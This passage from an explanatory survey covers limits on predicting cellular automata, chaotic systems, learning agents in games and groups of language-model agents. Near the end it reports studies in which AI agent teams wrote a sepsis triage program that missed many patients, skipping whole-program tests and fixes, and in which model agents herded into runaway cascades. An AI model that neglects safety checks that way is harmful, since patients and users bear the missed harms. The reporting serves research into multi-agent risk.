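The physicist Stephen Wolfram had already argued that shortcuts are rare. In *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics*, Wolfram (1985) calls a system *computationally irreducible* if the only general way to find its outcome is to follow its evolution step by step. Most of his examples are *cellular automata*, rows of cells that all update at once according to the same rule. If each cell is 0 or 1 and its next value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours, there are 256 possible rules.

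Under rule 30, a cell becomes 1 if its left neighbour is 1 and both the cell and its right neighbour are 0, or if its left neighbour is 0 and at least one of the other two is 1. If the row starts with a single 1, the successive values of that cell look random. Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, reports that 500,025,038 of the first billion are 1. He asked for a proof that settles whether computing the nth value always takes effort at least proportional to n. According to Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, this question was still open in October 2026. Rule 30 might therefore have a shortcut, even though it is the best-known candidate for irreducibility.

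Some limits on shortcuts have been proved. Certain cellular automata can simulate every Turing machine, so it is undecidable whether a pattern in them will ever die out. Wolfram notes that the corresponding problem for a finite row of cells is PSPACE-complete, which rules out a polynomial-time algorithm if P ≠ PSPACE, as is widely believed but unproved. If memory can grow without limit, no such assumption is needed. The time hierarchy theorem implies that no algorithm can predict every Turing machine's state after T steps in time polynomial in the length of the machine's description and the logarithm of T.

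These theorems show that no single shortcut works for all programs or all starting states, but they don't rule out a shortcut for a particular run. In *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram makes the much broader claim that practically every system whose behaviour is not obviously simple is irreducible. He derives this from his Principle of Computational Equivalence, which holds that almost all such systems have the same computational power. The principle is a conjecture, and systems that appear to have no shortcut support it only weakly because, as *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (2011) points out, there may be a shortcut we don't know.

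*Explaining Emergence* (2023) argues that the definition of irreducibility should also cover systems whose exact steps can be skipped only by taking very similar ones. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, give a formal definition that allows for this. They prove that if a system meets it, no method of computing the nth state is faster than simulation. To apply this result to rule 30, someone would still have to prove that rule 30 meets the definition.

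### Chaos and undecidability

In a *chaotic* system, small errors in our knowledge of the starting state grow exponentially. Suppose the state is a number between 0 and 1, and each step removes the first digit after the decimal point, so that 0.31415… becomes 0.1415… If we know the first six digits, we can predict the leading digit for the next five steps but not for the sixth. Measuring the starting state ten times more precisely extends the forecast by only one step.

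But if we know the starting state exactly, we can compute any later state without running the system. If the starting state is 1/7, or 0.142857142857…, the digits repeat every six places. Dividing 10¹⁰⁰ by 6 leaves a remainder of 4, so the state after 10¹⁰⁰ steps is 0.571428…, or 4/7. *Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems* (Moore, 1990) describes systems of this kind as "chaotic, but not complex", because predicting them takes a lot of information but almost no computation.

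Moore changed the rule so that each step replaces a few digits near the decimal point and then shifts the whole sequence left or right. The digits it replaces determine both the new digits and the shift. With digits on both sides of the point, such a system can simulate any Turing machine, much as the neural agent in a loop did with two real numbers. Moore showed how a single particle bouncing between a finite number of curved mirrors can carry out the same steps.

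Whether the particle ever enters a particular region is then undecidable, even if we know its starting position exactly. We can compute its position after any given number of steps by running the system, but if it has not entered the region after a million steps, it might still enter later. The question can be undecidable even when errors in the starting position grow slowly, and in one of Moore's examples they grow more slowly than exponentially. Better measurements, which would improve a forecast of a chaotic system, would not make Moore's question decidable.

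This result requires a position with infinitely many digits. Quanta Magazine's *‘Next-Level’ Chaos Traces the True Limit of Predictability* (2025) notes that no experiment has infinite precision. In the article, David Wolpert, who studies the limits of knowledge, says such results are profound but have no implications for humans. Moore disagrees, and other physicists point out that infinite models are essential for describing finite things such as the ocean. This assumption is closer to reality for software agents, because they store digits exactly and can often be given more memory.

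An agent inside a system may be unable to predict it simply because the agent sees only part of it. Toole and Page, in *Predicting Cellular Automata*, tested how well an observer who sees only one cell and its two neighbours can predict that cell's value 53 steps later. One of the 256 rules makes every cell copy the neighbour on one side. An observer who saw the whole row could easily predict the cell, because each value just moves along the row. But the local observer can only guess, because the value that will arrive is still outside its view. Adding observers doesn't necessarily help. Under a rule that makes each cell adopt the majority value among itself and its neighbours, a single observer was right 95 per cent of the time, while a vote among three adjacent observers was right only 91 per cent of the time.

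### Predicting less detail

We rarely need to know the exact state of every agent. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, searched for simpler cellular automata that reproduce the large-scale behaviour of complicated ones. They divide the row into blocks of N cells and replace each block with a single *coarse* cell, whose value depends only on that block. This *coarse-graining* works if running a new rule for one step on the coarse cells always gives the same row as running the original rule for N steps and then simplifying.

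In Rule 146, for example, a cell becomes 1 if it and its neighbours are 111, 100 or 001, and otherwise becomes 0. The resulting patterns look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld group the cells in threes and set a coarse cell to 1 only if all three of its cells are 1.

We can check by hand that this works. Three adjacent 1s can arise only from five adjacent 1s one step earlier, and so only from nine three steps earlier. A coarse cell is therefore 1 after one coarse step if and only if it and both its neighbours were 1 before. After t coarse steps, it is 1 if and only if it and the t nearest coarse cells on each side were all 1 at the start. For any t, we can use this shortcut to calculate how long solid blocks of 1s will last, but not to predict the irregular patterns between them.

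Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse-grainings for 240 of the 256 rules. These include rule 110, which can simulate any Turing machine and was, as far as they knew, the only one of the 256 proved irreducible. One of its coarse-grainings is completely predictable, but it records only where the pattern 01010 occurs. Rule 110 never produces this pattern, so after the first step the prediction is always that the pattern is absent. The prediction for rule 146 is more informative, but nobody had proved that rule irreducible. Rule 30 is among the 16 for which they found no coarse-graining. They didn't know whether they failed because of limited computing power or something deeper.

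A coarse-graining can discard two types of detail. Some differences between blocks never affect what happens later. Removing them loses nothing in the long run, but leaves the coarse system as complex as the original. Other differences affect later events, possibly across the whole row, but never change the value of a coarse cell. We can turn an irreducible system into a predictable one only by discarding differences of this second type, and the forecast then can't answer questions that depend on them.

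Coarse-graining is stricter than the abstractions used in verification, because a forecast needs exactly one next state for each current one.

Counting the agents in each state, instead of tracking them individually, is also a coarse-graining. It works for every control rule in the model of Buss and colleagues, because the current counts determine the next ones. But it doesn't make the hard cases predictable. The simulated Turing machine stores its entire tape in the counts, so predicting them is as hard as predicting every agent.

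## Can agents that learn from one another be predicted?

A learning agent changes its behaviour based on how well its past actions worked. When several agents learn at once, each keeps changing the conditions the others are learning about. How well they can be predicted depends partly on whether the forecaster is one of them. A participating agent sees only the others' actions, and acting on a forecast may change what they do next. An outside observer may know every agent's payoffs and learning rule, and can make forecasts without affecting the agents.

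### Forecasts that change the behaviour they forecast

In the game of matching pennies, players A and B each turn a coin to heads or tails. A wins a dollar from B if the coins match and loses a dollar to B if they don't. The game has one *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In this equilibrium, each player chooses heads with a probability of one half, so each can predict the probabilities of the other's next move but not the move itself.

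In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), Foster and Young changed one detail of this game. The prize is now an ice cream, a milk shake, a coke or a bag of chips, depending on the coins. Each player knows how much they like each prize, but not how much the other player does. They play once a day and can see all past moves.

Suppose B has been alternating, so A forecasts tails and A's best move is to play tails with certainty. If B also forecasts well, B expects tails and plays heads, which makes A's forecast wrong. The same thing happens with any pair of definite moves, so both forecasts can be good only if at least one player randomises.

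A strictly rational player randomises only if both moves have exactly the same expected value. If B thinks A will play heads with probability 0.127, B will randomise only if B's tastes for the four prizes make both moves equally good at exactly that probability. Those tastes were fixed before the first day and could have taken any values in a continuous range. B's forecast depends only on the moves so far, so only finitely many forecasts are possible on any given day. The probability that B's tastes make the moves equally good at any of these forecasts is zero. Every day, therefore, at least one player makes a bad forecast.

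This argument assumes that the players care only about today's prize. Foster and Young's theorem also covers players who plan ahead. It makes these assumptions:

- **The game.** Two players have opposed interests, and every Nash equilibrium uses every action with some probability. Before play begins, chance adds a small amount to each payoff, and each player learns only their own payoffs.
- **Rationality.** After every possible history, each player's plan maximises their expected payoff given their forecast. Later payoffs may count for less than earlier ones.
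- **Learning to predict.** A player learns to predict if the average squared gap between the forecast probabilities and the opponent's actual probabilities tends to zero. Bad forecasts are allowed if they become rare enough.

If the random amounts are small enough, then for almost all payoffs it is certain that at least one player never learns to predict. Play also fails to come close to a Nash equilibrium. Both results hold for every learning rule that relies only on observed actions.

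For patient players, the proof starts from a long stretch in which both forecast well. Their gains nearly cancel out, so neither can expect to win much. Each must then randomise in every round, because the other could profit from a predictable move. This again requires the payoffs to balance exactly, which has probability zero.

The theorem depends on strict rationality. If the random amounts are at most one cent, two players who each toss a fair coin and expect the other to do the same both forecast perfectly. Each loses at most a cent per round compared with the best possible reply. The theorem doesn't cover players who can read each other's programs, or games in which one action is always best. A corollary extends the result to any finite game with normally distributed random payoffs, but establishes only that the probability of failure is above zero.

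The theorem doesn't rule out prediction by an outside observer either. In *fictitious play*, each player assumes that the opponent will choose each action as often as in the past, and picks the best reply. Foster and Young point out that in games like matching pennies, the long-run frequencies of the players' actions approach the Nash equilibrium. An observer who knew both players' payoffs and forecasting rules could also compute every move in advance, because players who care only about their current payoff almost never randomise.

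### An observer who knows the learning rule

*Replicator dynamics* is one of the simplest models of learning. It describes how the probability xᵢ of each action i changes over time:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ × (payoff of action i − average payoff)

If A is the table of payoffs and x the list of probabilities, the payoff of action i is (Ax)ᵢ and the average payoff is xᵀAx. The equation also describes evolution, where xᵢ is the share of type i in a population.

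In rock-paper-scissors, a win scores 1 point and a loss scores −1. If the shares of rock, paper and scissors are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, rock scores 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, paper scores 0.3 and scissors scores −0.2, while the average score is zero. Over a time step of 0.1, rock's share falls to 0.495, paper's rises to 0.309 and scissors' falls to 0.196.

We can predict that the shares in this game will never reach the equilibrium, because their product stays constant under the equation. The product starts at 0.03, but at the equilibrium, where each share is one third, it would be about 0.037.

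No such method works for every game. Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2022), in *No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete*, construct a game in which replicator dynamics can simulate any Turing machine. They build it in three steps:

1. They start from an earlier result about a point that moves on a sphere in 18-dimensional space. Its velocity is given by polynomials, and it enters a certain region exactly if a Turing machine halts with a certain output.
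2. They extend the equations to the surrounding space, so that points off the sphere are drawn towards it, and shift everything so that all coordinates are positive.
3. They turn the polynomials into a payoff table. Each product of coordinates, such as x²y, becomes a variable of its own. The growth rate of x²y is twice that of x plus that of y, so every growth rate is a weighted sum of the new variables. Replicator dynamics has this form too, with payoffs as the weights.

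No algorithm can determine, for every starting point, whether play will ever enter a given region, even when given the payoffs, the learning rule and the exact starting point. The game needs at most about 1.25 × 10¹⁷ actions, a bound that Andrade and colleagues consider loose.

Andrade and colleagues also conclude that it is undecidable in general whether learning converges to an equilibrium, because this is a special case of whether learning reaches a region. That doesn't follow, since a special case of an undecidable problem can be decidable. Their proof concerns regions that represent the output of a Turing machine and doesn't show that these regions contain equilibria.

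Computers learn in separate steps, usually with a rule such as *multiplicative weights*, which multiplies the weight of each action by a factor that depends on its latest payoff. Replicator dynamics is the limit of this rule as the steps shrink toward zero. With larger steps, the rule can deviate from replicator dynamics. In the rock-paper-scissors example, a single step of size 0.1 lowers the product of the shares from 0.03 to about 0.02998, although replicator dynamics keeps it constant. Andrade and colleagues bound this error, but their bound grows exponentially with the number of steps. They can make the steps small enough for a computation of known length but not for one that may run forever, so their result for multiplicative weights covers only bounded computations.

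This gap still appears to be open. *One Polynomial Field for Every Euler Step and the Flow* (Bournez, October 2026) lists the result as covering only bounded computations. Bournez does show that errors need not ruin a long computation. For every Turing machine that always halts, the paper constructs polynomial equations that carry out the same computation in continuous time and in steps of any size up to 1. But these equations don't come from a game, so they don't settle the question for multiplicative weights.

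It is risky to predict the outcome of learning by assuming that the players end up at a Nash equilibrium, as Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) explain in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*. After more than seventy years of research, nobody knows a learning rule that reaches an equilibrium in every game and whose individual steps are easy to compute. The trivial rule of moving straight towards a particular equilibrium always works, but the players would have to find that equilibrium before taking the first step. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that a rule that always works and has easy steps exists only if there is also a polynomial-time algorithm for finding equilibria, and most researchers doubt that such an algorithm exists.

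### How often learning fails to settle

Andrade and colleagues constructed their game specially, so we can't infer from it how most games behave. In *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, Galla and Farmer (2011) generated random two-player games with 50 moves for each player. The players kept a score for each move, based on what it would have earned in the past, and chose moves with higher scores more often. Their strategies tended to settle if they forgot the past quickly and one player's gain was roughly the other's loss. If they had long memories and their payoffs were unrelated, their strategies usually cycled or became chaotic. In the most complex case shown, the probability of a move could fall as low as 10⁻⁷² and later surge.

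Short-term forecasts of a chaotic system are sometimes possible. If the system's motion depends on only a few independent quantities, an observer can find a similar past moment and see what happened next. With many such quantities, a close match almost never occurs. Galla and Farmer therefore conjecture that some games are unlearnable by any method, although they tested only one family of learning rules.

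Adding players makes learning harder to predict. *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (Sanders, Galla and Farmer, 2016) finds that the range of conditions under which learning reliably settles on one outcome shrinks towards zero as the number of players grows. The result rests mainly on a calculation for games with very many actions, because large games are hard to simulate. A game with ten players and ten actions each already needs a table of 100 billion payoffs.

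Chan and Galla (2026), in *Complex dynamics in the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick game*, study many players with only two actions each. In every round, each player picks an action and uses it against all the others. Two numbers largely determine what happens:

- λ measures how quickly players forget, relative to how strongly they respond to past payoffs.
- Γ measures how well their interests align, from −1 for pure conflict to 1 for full agreement.

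If no player has a built-in preference for either action, learning becomes unstable when λ falls below (1 + Γ)/2, with payoffs measured on a suitable scale. For Γ = −0.5, the threshold is 0.25. In a simulation with 100 players, everyone settled on choosing each action half the time when λ was 0.3, but the probabilities kept fluctuating in the same game when λ was 0.1. When players' interests align, learning below the threshold usually settles, but on one of many possible outcomes. Built-in preferences make learning more stable because they keep players closer to the actions they favour.

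Chan and Galla see growing evidence that chaos is the norm in competitive games. Their own simulations support a weaker claim. They counted a run as not converging if it hadn't settled within 50,000 steps, which doesn't distinguish chaos from a very long delay. Galla and Farmer had seen irregular runs that suddenly settled. The payoffs in these games are also random, while markets and traffic have structure that may make them more or less stable. Even so, these studies offer a useful way to predict from a few numbers, before running the agents, whether learning is likely to settle.

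### Known averages, unknown next moves

Chaotic learning can still have predictable averages. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Invariant Measures for Chaotic Game Dynamics*, study a large population of drivers who choose between two routes every day. The cost of each route is proportional to its traffic, and all drivers use multiplicative weights. Let x be the share of drivers on route 1, and b the share at which both routes cost the same, which is the Nash equilibrium. The next day's share is

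x / (x + (1 − x)e^(a(x − b)))

The number a increases with the learning rate and the size of the population. If a is below 2/(b(1 − b)), the share settles at b. If a is above that value, too many drivers switch at once and the share overshoots. With a learning rate of 1 per cent and b near 0.375, this happens once the population exceeds about 850 in the model's units.

Bielawski and colleagues find a chaotic case near a = 31.047 and b = 0.374875. The table compares two runs that use these values but have starting shares 0.1 percentage points apart.

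| Day | Share on route 1, first run | Share on route 1, second run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.1% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 5 | 35.1% | 34.8% |
| 17 | 37.9% | 45.5% |
| 18 | 35.1% | 6.5% |
| 19 | 53.2% | 99.9% |
| Average of days 1 to 18 | 37.5% | 36.2% |

By day 18 a forecast based on the other run is useless, but both averages are close to b. To see why, we can replace the share x with a score, s = ln(x/(1 − x))/a. The rule then becomes

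next score = s + b − x

Each day, the score rises by b and falls by that day's share, so over T days it changes by T × b minus the sum of the daily shares. When the score is above its equilibrium value, it falls by less than 1 − b, and when it is below that value, it rises by less than b. In both runs it therefore stays within a range of width 1, which is an inductive invariant like those in safety proofs. The average share over T days must then be within 1/T of b. After 1,000 days, the average is within 0.1 percentage points of 37.5 per cent, even if we don't know how many drivers will take route 1 the next day.

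The average share isn't enough to predict the average cost. The drivers' total cost is proportional to b(1 − b) + (x − b)², so its average also depends on how widely the shares scatter around b. In the first run, the average cost over 18 days is about 59 per cent higher than at the equilibrium, although the average share is almost exactly b.

Bielawski and colleagues find the long-run cost by averaging the cost over a *natural invariant measure*, which is the distribution of shares that typical runs produce over a long time. The same method works for payoffs and for *regret*, which is how much better a player would have done by always choosing the best single action.

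There may be more than one such distribution. For a = 26 and b = 0.3868, some starting shares lead to a four-day cycle and others to a six-day cycle. The average share is b in both, but the average cost can depend on the starting share. Bielawski and colleagues analyse only games with two routes in which all drivers learn at the same rate. They leave open how to find these distributions in larger games and how much computation that would take.

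Agents that learn can do far worse on average than equilibrium theory suggests. In *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026) study routes whose travel time grows with the pth power of traffic. They prove that learning can lead to an average total travel time 2ᵖ times the optimum. For instance, suppose all drivers switch back and forth together between two identical routes. The route in use then carries twice the traffic it would if they split evenly, so each driver's trip takes 2ᵖ times as long, or 1,024 times as long for p = 10. Drivers who learn slowly enough avoid this, but they must learn more slowly as their number grows.

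### Playing against a known learning rule

A player who knows an opponent's learning rule avoids the problem that Foster and Young describe, because the player can calculate how the opponent will respond to any sequence of moves. But choosing the best sequence can still be hard. In *Planning Against Learning in Rank-1 Games*, Overman (2026) studies this choice against an opponent who follows replicator dynamics. Earlier work found an efficient method for games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Overman proves that even a slight departure from such games can make it NP-hard to approximate the best achievable reward to within a fixed amount. This is true even though an algorithm can find equilibria of the games in the proof in polynomial time, and even if the planning player must use one strategy throughout.

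*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) describes a similar result for learners that use multiplicative weights. Such a learner's next step is easy to compute, but it is hard to find moves that earn close to the best possible total reward. A player can therefore predict the effect of any one plan but may be unable to find the best one, because there are too many to try.

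## Can the behaviour of groups of language model agents be predicted?

Replicator dynamics can be written in one line, but the rule that a language model follows has billions of parameters, so nobody can write down the equations for a group of such agents and solve them. A forecaster can instead describe a situation to one agent, ask for its decision hundreds of times, and count the answers, which is rarely possible with people. If the counts capture how an agent responds to the others, they may be enough to predict what a thousand agents will do together.

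### Replacing the agents with an average

The *mean-field approximation* describes a large population by the fraction of agents in each state instead of by individual agents, which makes it a form of coarse-graining. Suppose that in every round, each agent looks at three random others and shares a post if at least two of them shared it in the round before. If x is the fraction of agents that shared, all three did so with probability x³, and exactly two did with probability 3x²(1 − x). The next fraction is the sum of these:

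f(x) = x²(3 − 2x)

A starting value of 0.45 falls to about 0.425, then to 0.389 and 0.336, and is below 0.001 after eight rounds. A starting value of 0.55 rises to about 0.575 and is above 0.999 after eight rounds. The value 0.5 is therefore a *tipping point*, where a small difference at the start decides whether everyone ends up sharing or nobody does.

In a finite group, f(x) is only the average result. With 100 agents, chance moves the fraction by about 0.05 in a round, just as 100 coin tosses rarely give exactly 50 heads. We can't predict the outcome when the fraction starts near 0.5, and even when it starts at 0.45, more than one run in ten ends with everyone sharing. With 10,000 agents, chance moves the fraction by only about 0.005, and sharing practically always dies out when the fraction starts at 0.45.

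Forecast errors grow or shrink in the same way. Near 0.5, each round multiplies an error by about 1.5, while near 0 or 1 the error shrinks. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) gives the general bound. If every step shrinks errors, the total error stays bounded however long the run lasts, but if steps enlarge them, it may grow exponentially.

Whether an average is good enough also depends on what the agents see. If they all respond to the same overall figure, the error falls with the square root of their number, so a hundred times as many agents means a tenth of the error. If they respond to their own community, adding agents may not help. Suppose half the agents live in a community where 10 per cent share and the other half in one where 50 per cent do. The overall fraction is 0.3, so the forecast is f(0.3) = 0.216. But the two communities move to 0.028 and 0.5, which average 0.264.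 Calculating each community separately corrects the forecast.

Itkin checked this pattern on 13 sets of answers from language models from five companies, and it held for 12 of the sets. The simulated agents followed simple formulas fitted to those answers, so the test doesn't show how well the formulas represent the models themselves.

### Posts that spread through a network

*Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) compared such forecasts with full simulations, in which Mistral 7B, a small open language model, made every decision for each of 1,000 agents. The prompt gave an agent a short political post and how many of the accounts it followed had shared the post, such as 2 out of 10, and asked whether to share it too. An agent that declined was asked again whenever the number rose. Agents never withdrew a share, and they did not remember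 earlier decisions.

Baumann and Starnini connected the agents in three kinds of network: a sparse random one with two contacts per agent on average, a denser random one with five, and one with hubs, where most agents had three to five contacts but some had up to 155. For four posts, they ran 100 simulations per network at each of up to 12 starting fractions of agents sharing the post. The tipping point depended on the post and the network. In the network with hubs, one post reached half of all agents if 5.6 per cent shared it at the start, while another needed 14.7 per cent.

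To predict these results, they asked single agents the same question 200 times for each combination of m and k, where m of an agent's k contacts had shared the post. The probability that an agent shared the post depended on more than the fraction m/k. When 2 of 10 contacts had shared it, the probability was at most 1 per cent. When 20 of 100 had, it was between 20 and 94 per cent, depending on the post.

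An agent may face the choice of whether to share several times, so the forecast has to combine the probabilities from each occasion. If an agent shares with probability 0.1 when one contact has shared, 0.3 when two have and 0.5 when three have, the probability that it has shared by the third occasion is 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 68.5 per cent. The mean-field calculation averages such probabilities over the possible numbers of sharing contacts and over agents with different numbers of contacts. It starts from the initial sharers and repeats until the result stops changing.

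The forecasts closely matched the full simulations, including the tipping points, although one post, about defunding the police, spread slightly earlier than predicted. Small errors in the measured probabilities could explain the difference, because such errors have the largest effect near a tipping point.

Baumann and Starnini also made forecasts with a single response curve per post and network, averaged over all numbers of contacts. In the network with hubs, they forecast that the posts would take off from almost no initial sharers, while the full measurements gave a threshold of 4 to 13 per cent. The predicted final share of agents was off by 17 to 38 percentage points on average. The curve weighted every number of contacts equally, so the 11 per cent of agents with ten or more contacts accounted for 94 per cent of the average. Other weightings did not remove the error.

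A fixed correction cannot repair the averaged curve's error, because the direction of the error depends on the post. In the sparse network, the curve failed to predict the spread of a post about the right to own a gun. Agents with three contacts shared this post 82 per cent of the time after one contact had shared it, but the curve predicted 45 per cent.

The success of the full measurements is not very surprising, because the simulated agents saw only the post and two numbers, and the measurements covered exactly those numbers. It is more informative that the forecast fails badly when it leaves out one of the numbers. The study covers one model, one prompt and four posts. Agents with memories or different personalities would need further measurements, and measuring the effect of just two numbers already took about two million queries per post.

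### Groups that exchange arguments

Agents that write to each other respond to far more than a count. *Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026) studied about 10,000 groups, most with 32 agents, that each discussed a question for eight rounds. The questions were either political statements to accept or reject, or mathematics problems with two possible answers. Each agent had its own profile and friendly or unfriendly connections to other agents.

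They ignored the text of the messages and fitted a formula adapted from the physics of magnets. If we write each opinion as +1 or −1, the probability that an agent's next opinion is +1 is

1 / (1 + e^(−h)), where h = g + aF + bU

Here g is the agent's own leaning on the question, F is the sum of its friendly contacts' opinions, and U is the same sum for unfriendly ones. The numbers a and b measure how strongly each kind of contact influences the agent.

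Opinions rarely change from one round to the next, so a forecast of "no change" is usually right. El and colleagues therefore gave equal weight to changes and non-changes, so that this forecast would score 50 per cent. On questions not used for fitting, their formula scored 75 to 86 per cent for the next round, depending on the model and type of question. A mean-field version, in which all agents respond to the average opinion, scored 54 to 74 per cent. For whole discussions, the formula scored 61 to 77 per cent, only 4 to 13 percentage points better than assuming that no agent ever changes its opinion.

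The formula was better at predicting how often each kind of outcome occurs. El and colleagues sorted the groups into five types, such as those that kept their initial majority and those that overturned it. The predicted share of each type was off by an average of about 3 percentage points for mathematics and 5 for politics. But when they ran the same group four times with the same question and connections, the type often differed between runs. We can therefore estimate what share of groups will overturn their majority, but often can't predict whether a particular group will.

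Most of these agents used small models. One test used newer models, with 32 agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 on DeepSeek V4 Flash. The formula scored 80 to 82 per cent when predicting the next round and 67 to 70 per cent when predicting whole discussions.

### Herding in 13 models

In a 2006 experiment called Music Lab, people chose songs in several separate online markets. When they could see what others had downloaded, different songs became hits in different markets. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji et al., 2026) repeated the experiment with 13 language models and 48 newly generated songs. Each agent in turn picked four titles, read the lyrics and decided which of the four to recommend.

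For each model, Hashemi and colleagues created 17 separate "worlds":

- one in which 1,440 agents saw no information about earlier choices;
- eight in which 720 agents saw how many recommendations each song had;
- eight in which 720 agents saw these numbers and the list was also sorted by them.

Unpredictability here is the average difference in a song's share of recommendations between two worlds of the same kind. If a song gets 10 per cent in one world and 2 per cent in another, the difference is 8 percentage points. When agents chose independently, unpredictability was close to zero, so the result for one half of the agents was a good forecast for the other half. Unpredictability rose in every model once agents saw the numbers. In models that don't reason step by step before answering, it was more than twice the human level. In reasoning models it was modestly above the human level on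 average, though three of them (GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6) were slightly below it when the list was sorted.

The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a second measure, shows how far the shares pᵢ in a world differ from the shares qᵢ under independent choice. It is the sum of pᵢ × ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) over all songs. If two songs are equally popular under independent choice but split 90 to 10 in another world, the divergence is about 0.37. On average, the models' divergence was nine times the human value when agents saw the numbers and four times when the list was also sorted.

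These outcomes are hard to predict before the first agent chooses, but they become much easier to predict soon afterwards. The table compares a song's share under independent choice with its share among the first 30 agents in the same world as predictors of its popularity. A correlation of 1 means a perfect linear relationship.

| Population | Numbers shown: independent share | Numbers shown: first 30 | Sorted list: independent share | Sorted list: first 30 |
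|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Reasoning models, average | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Other models, average | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.93 |

The most extreme case was the small model Gemma 3 4B with a sorted list. The choices of the first 30 agents predicted those of the other 690 with a correlation of 0.998, compared with only 0.12 for the independent share. People also tended to correct early accidents. In 15 of 16 human markets, popularity moved closer to the independent ranking in the second half of the experiment. The language models showed no consistent movement in either direction.

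The comparison with humans is only rough. People were given different songs from the models, could sample as many as they liked, and downloaded songs instead of recommending them. They also tended to pick songs near the top of a list whatever its order, which most of the models hardly did. The models are easier to compare with each other, since they all had the same task. Those with higher scores on a general capability index herded less, which suggests that newer models might be more predictable in this task, but the study didn't test whether the trend continues.

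### Small changes of wording

Part of the unpredictability in these experiments comes from randomness in how a language model chooses its words. Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026) removed this randomness in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*. They ran committees of five agents on the small model Qwen2.5-7B, with software settings that made repeated runs produce exactly the same text. Each committee debated a policy question for 20 rounds and chose one of three options.

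In one sense, such a committee is perfectly predictable, because one run shows what every identical run will do. Shimao and colleagues then prepared 20 versions of each of 12 questions: the original, ten rephrasings and nine that differed only in formatting. They checked by hand that all versions contained the same facts and options. The committees often reached different decisions on different versions of the same question. *Fragility* is the share of a question's versions that did not produce the most common decision. A fragility of 0.6 means that only eight of the 20 versions produced the most common decision.

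When the agents judged independently, their decisions also varied with the wording, though often less. The debates usually amplified these existing differences.

Groups of commercial models behaved differently from run to run even when the wording stayed the same. Shimao and colleagues repeated identical committee runs at temperature 0, a setting that many users expect to remove nearly all randomness. They measured the rate λ at which the distance between the average preferences in different runs grew per round. On one health policy question, λ was 0.022 for five identical agents running on GPT-4.1 mini, which corresponds to the distance growing about 1.5-fold over 17 rounds. With five different models, λ was 0.095, which corresponds to fivefold growth. Assigning roles increased λ for identical models but reduced it for different ones. Showing agents only the last three arguments instead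 of the last 15 slowed the growth in all four scenarios where they tested it.

Shimao and colleagues don't claim to have proved chaos, although growth from small differences is typical of it. The distance between preferences has a maximum, so it can't grow exponentially for long, and 20 rounds are too few to establish long-term behaviour. A year earlier, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) had reported in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that they knew of no chaotic dynamics in the most advanced AI systems. The committee results don't settle whether such systems can be chaotic, but they show that even when a run can be repeated exactly, a similar input may lead to a different decision.

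### Do tests of single agents predict the group?

Hammond and colleagues warned that developers test AI systems in isolation, although the systems will increasingly interact and often behave differently in a network than alone. One of their experiments shows how small errors can add up. They had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, and asked it ten factual questions about each article after every rewrite. The share of correct answers fell from about 96 per cent to under 60 per cent by the eighth rewrite. Losing about 6 per cent of the remaining correct answers at each rewrite would produce this fall. In a simple chain like this, a test of one step can provide a rough forecast if somebody works out how the errors accumulate.

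Teams that divide up a task are harder to predict. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same programming tasks to a single agent and to a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95 per cent of cases meant treating at least 27 patients, which brings the average to $1,445, so the agents had to choose which goal to give up.

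The safety score was the share of sepsis cases that the program caught. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team scored 59 percentage points below the single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less for two less capable models. In a second task, a news recommender had to choose between avoiding misinformation and attracting views. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap in this task, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. Neither the single agent's score nor the same team's gap in the other task predicted the team's score.

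Transcripts of the sepsis runs suggest that the single agent did better because it usually tested the finished program and fixed it if it missed too many patients. Programmers in a team were less likely to test the whole program or to fix a problem outside their own part. In a statistical analysis across all five models, the single agent's advantage was 24 points, but it shrank to 4 points after Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it. The same behaviour explained much less of the gap in the recommender task.

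Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably close the gap. The most reliable remedy was to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole program and have the manager write down the safety requirements first. For one model in the recommender task, even this closed only part of the gap. Srinivasan and colleagues used only Claude models and chose tasks where earlier work had found a difference, so these figures don't show how large the gap is in a typical team.

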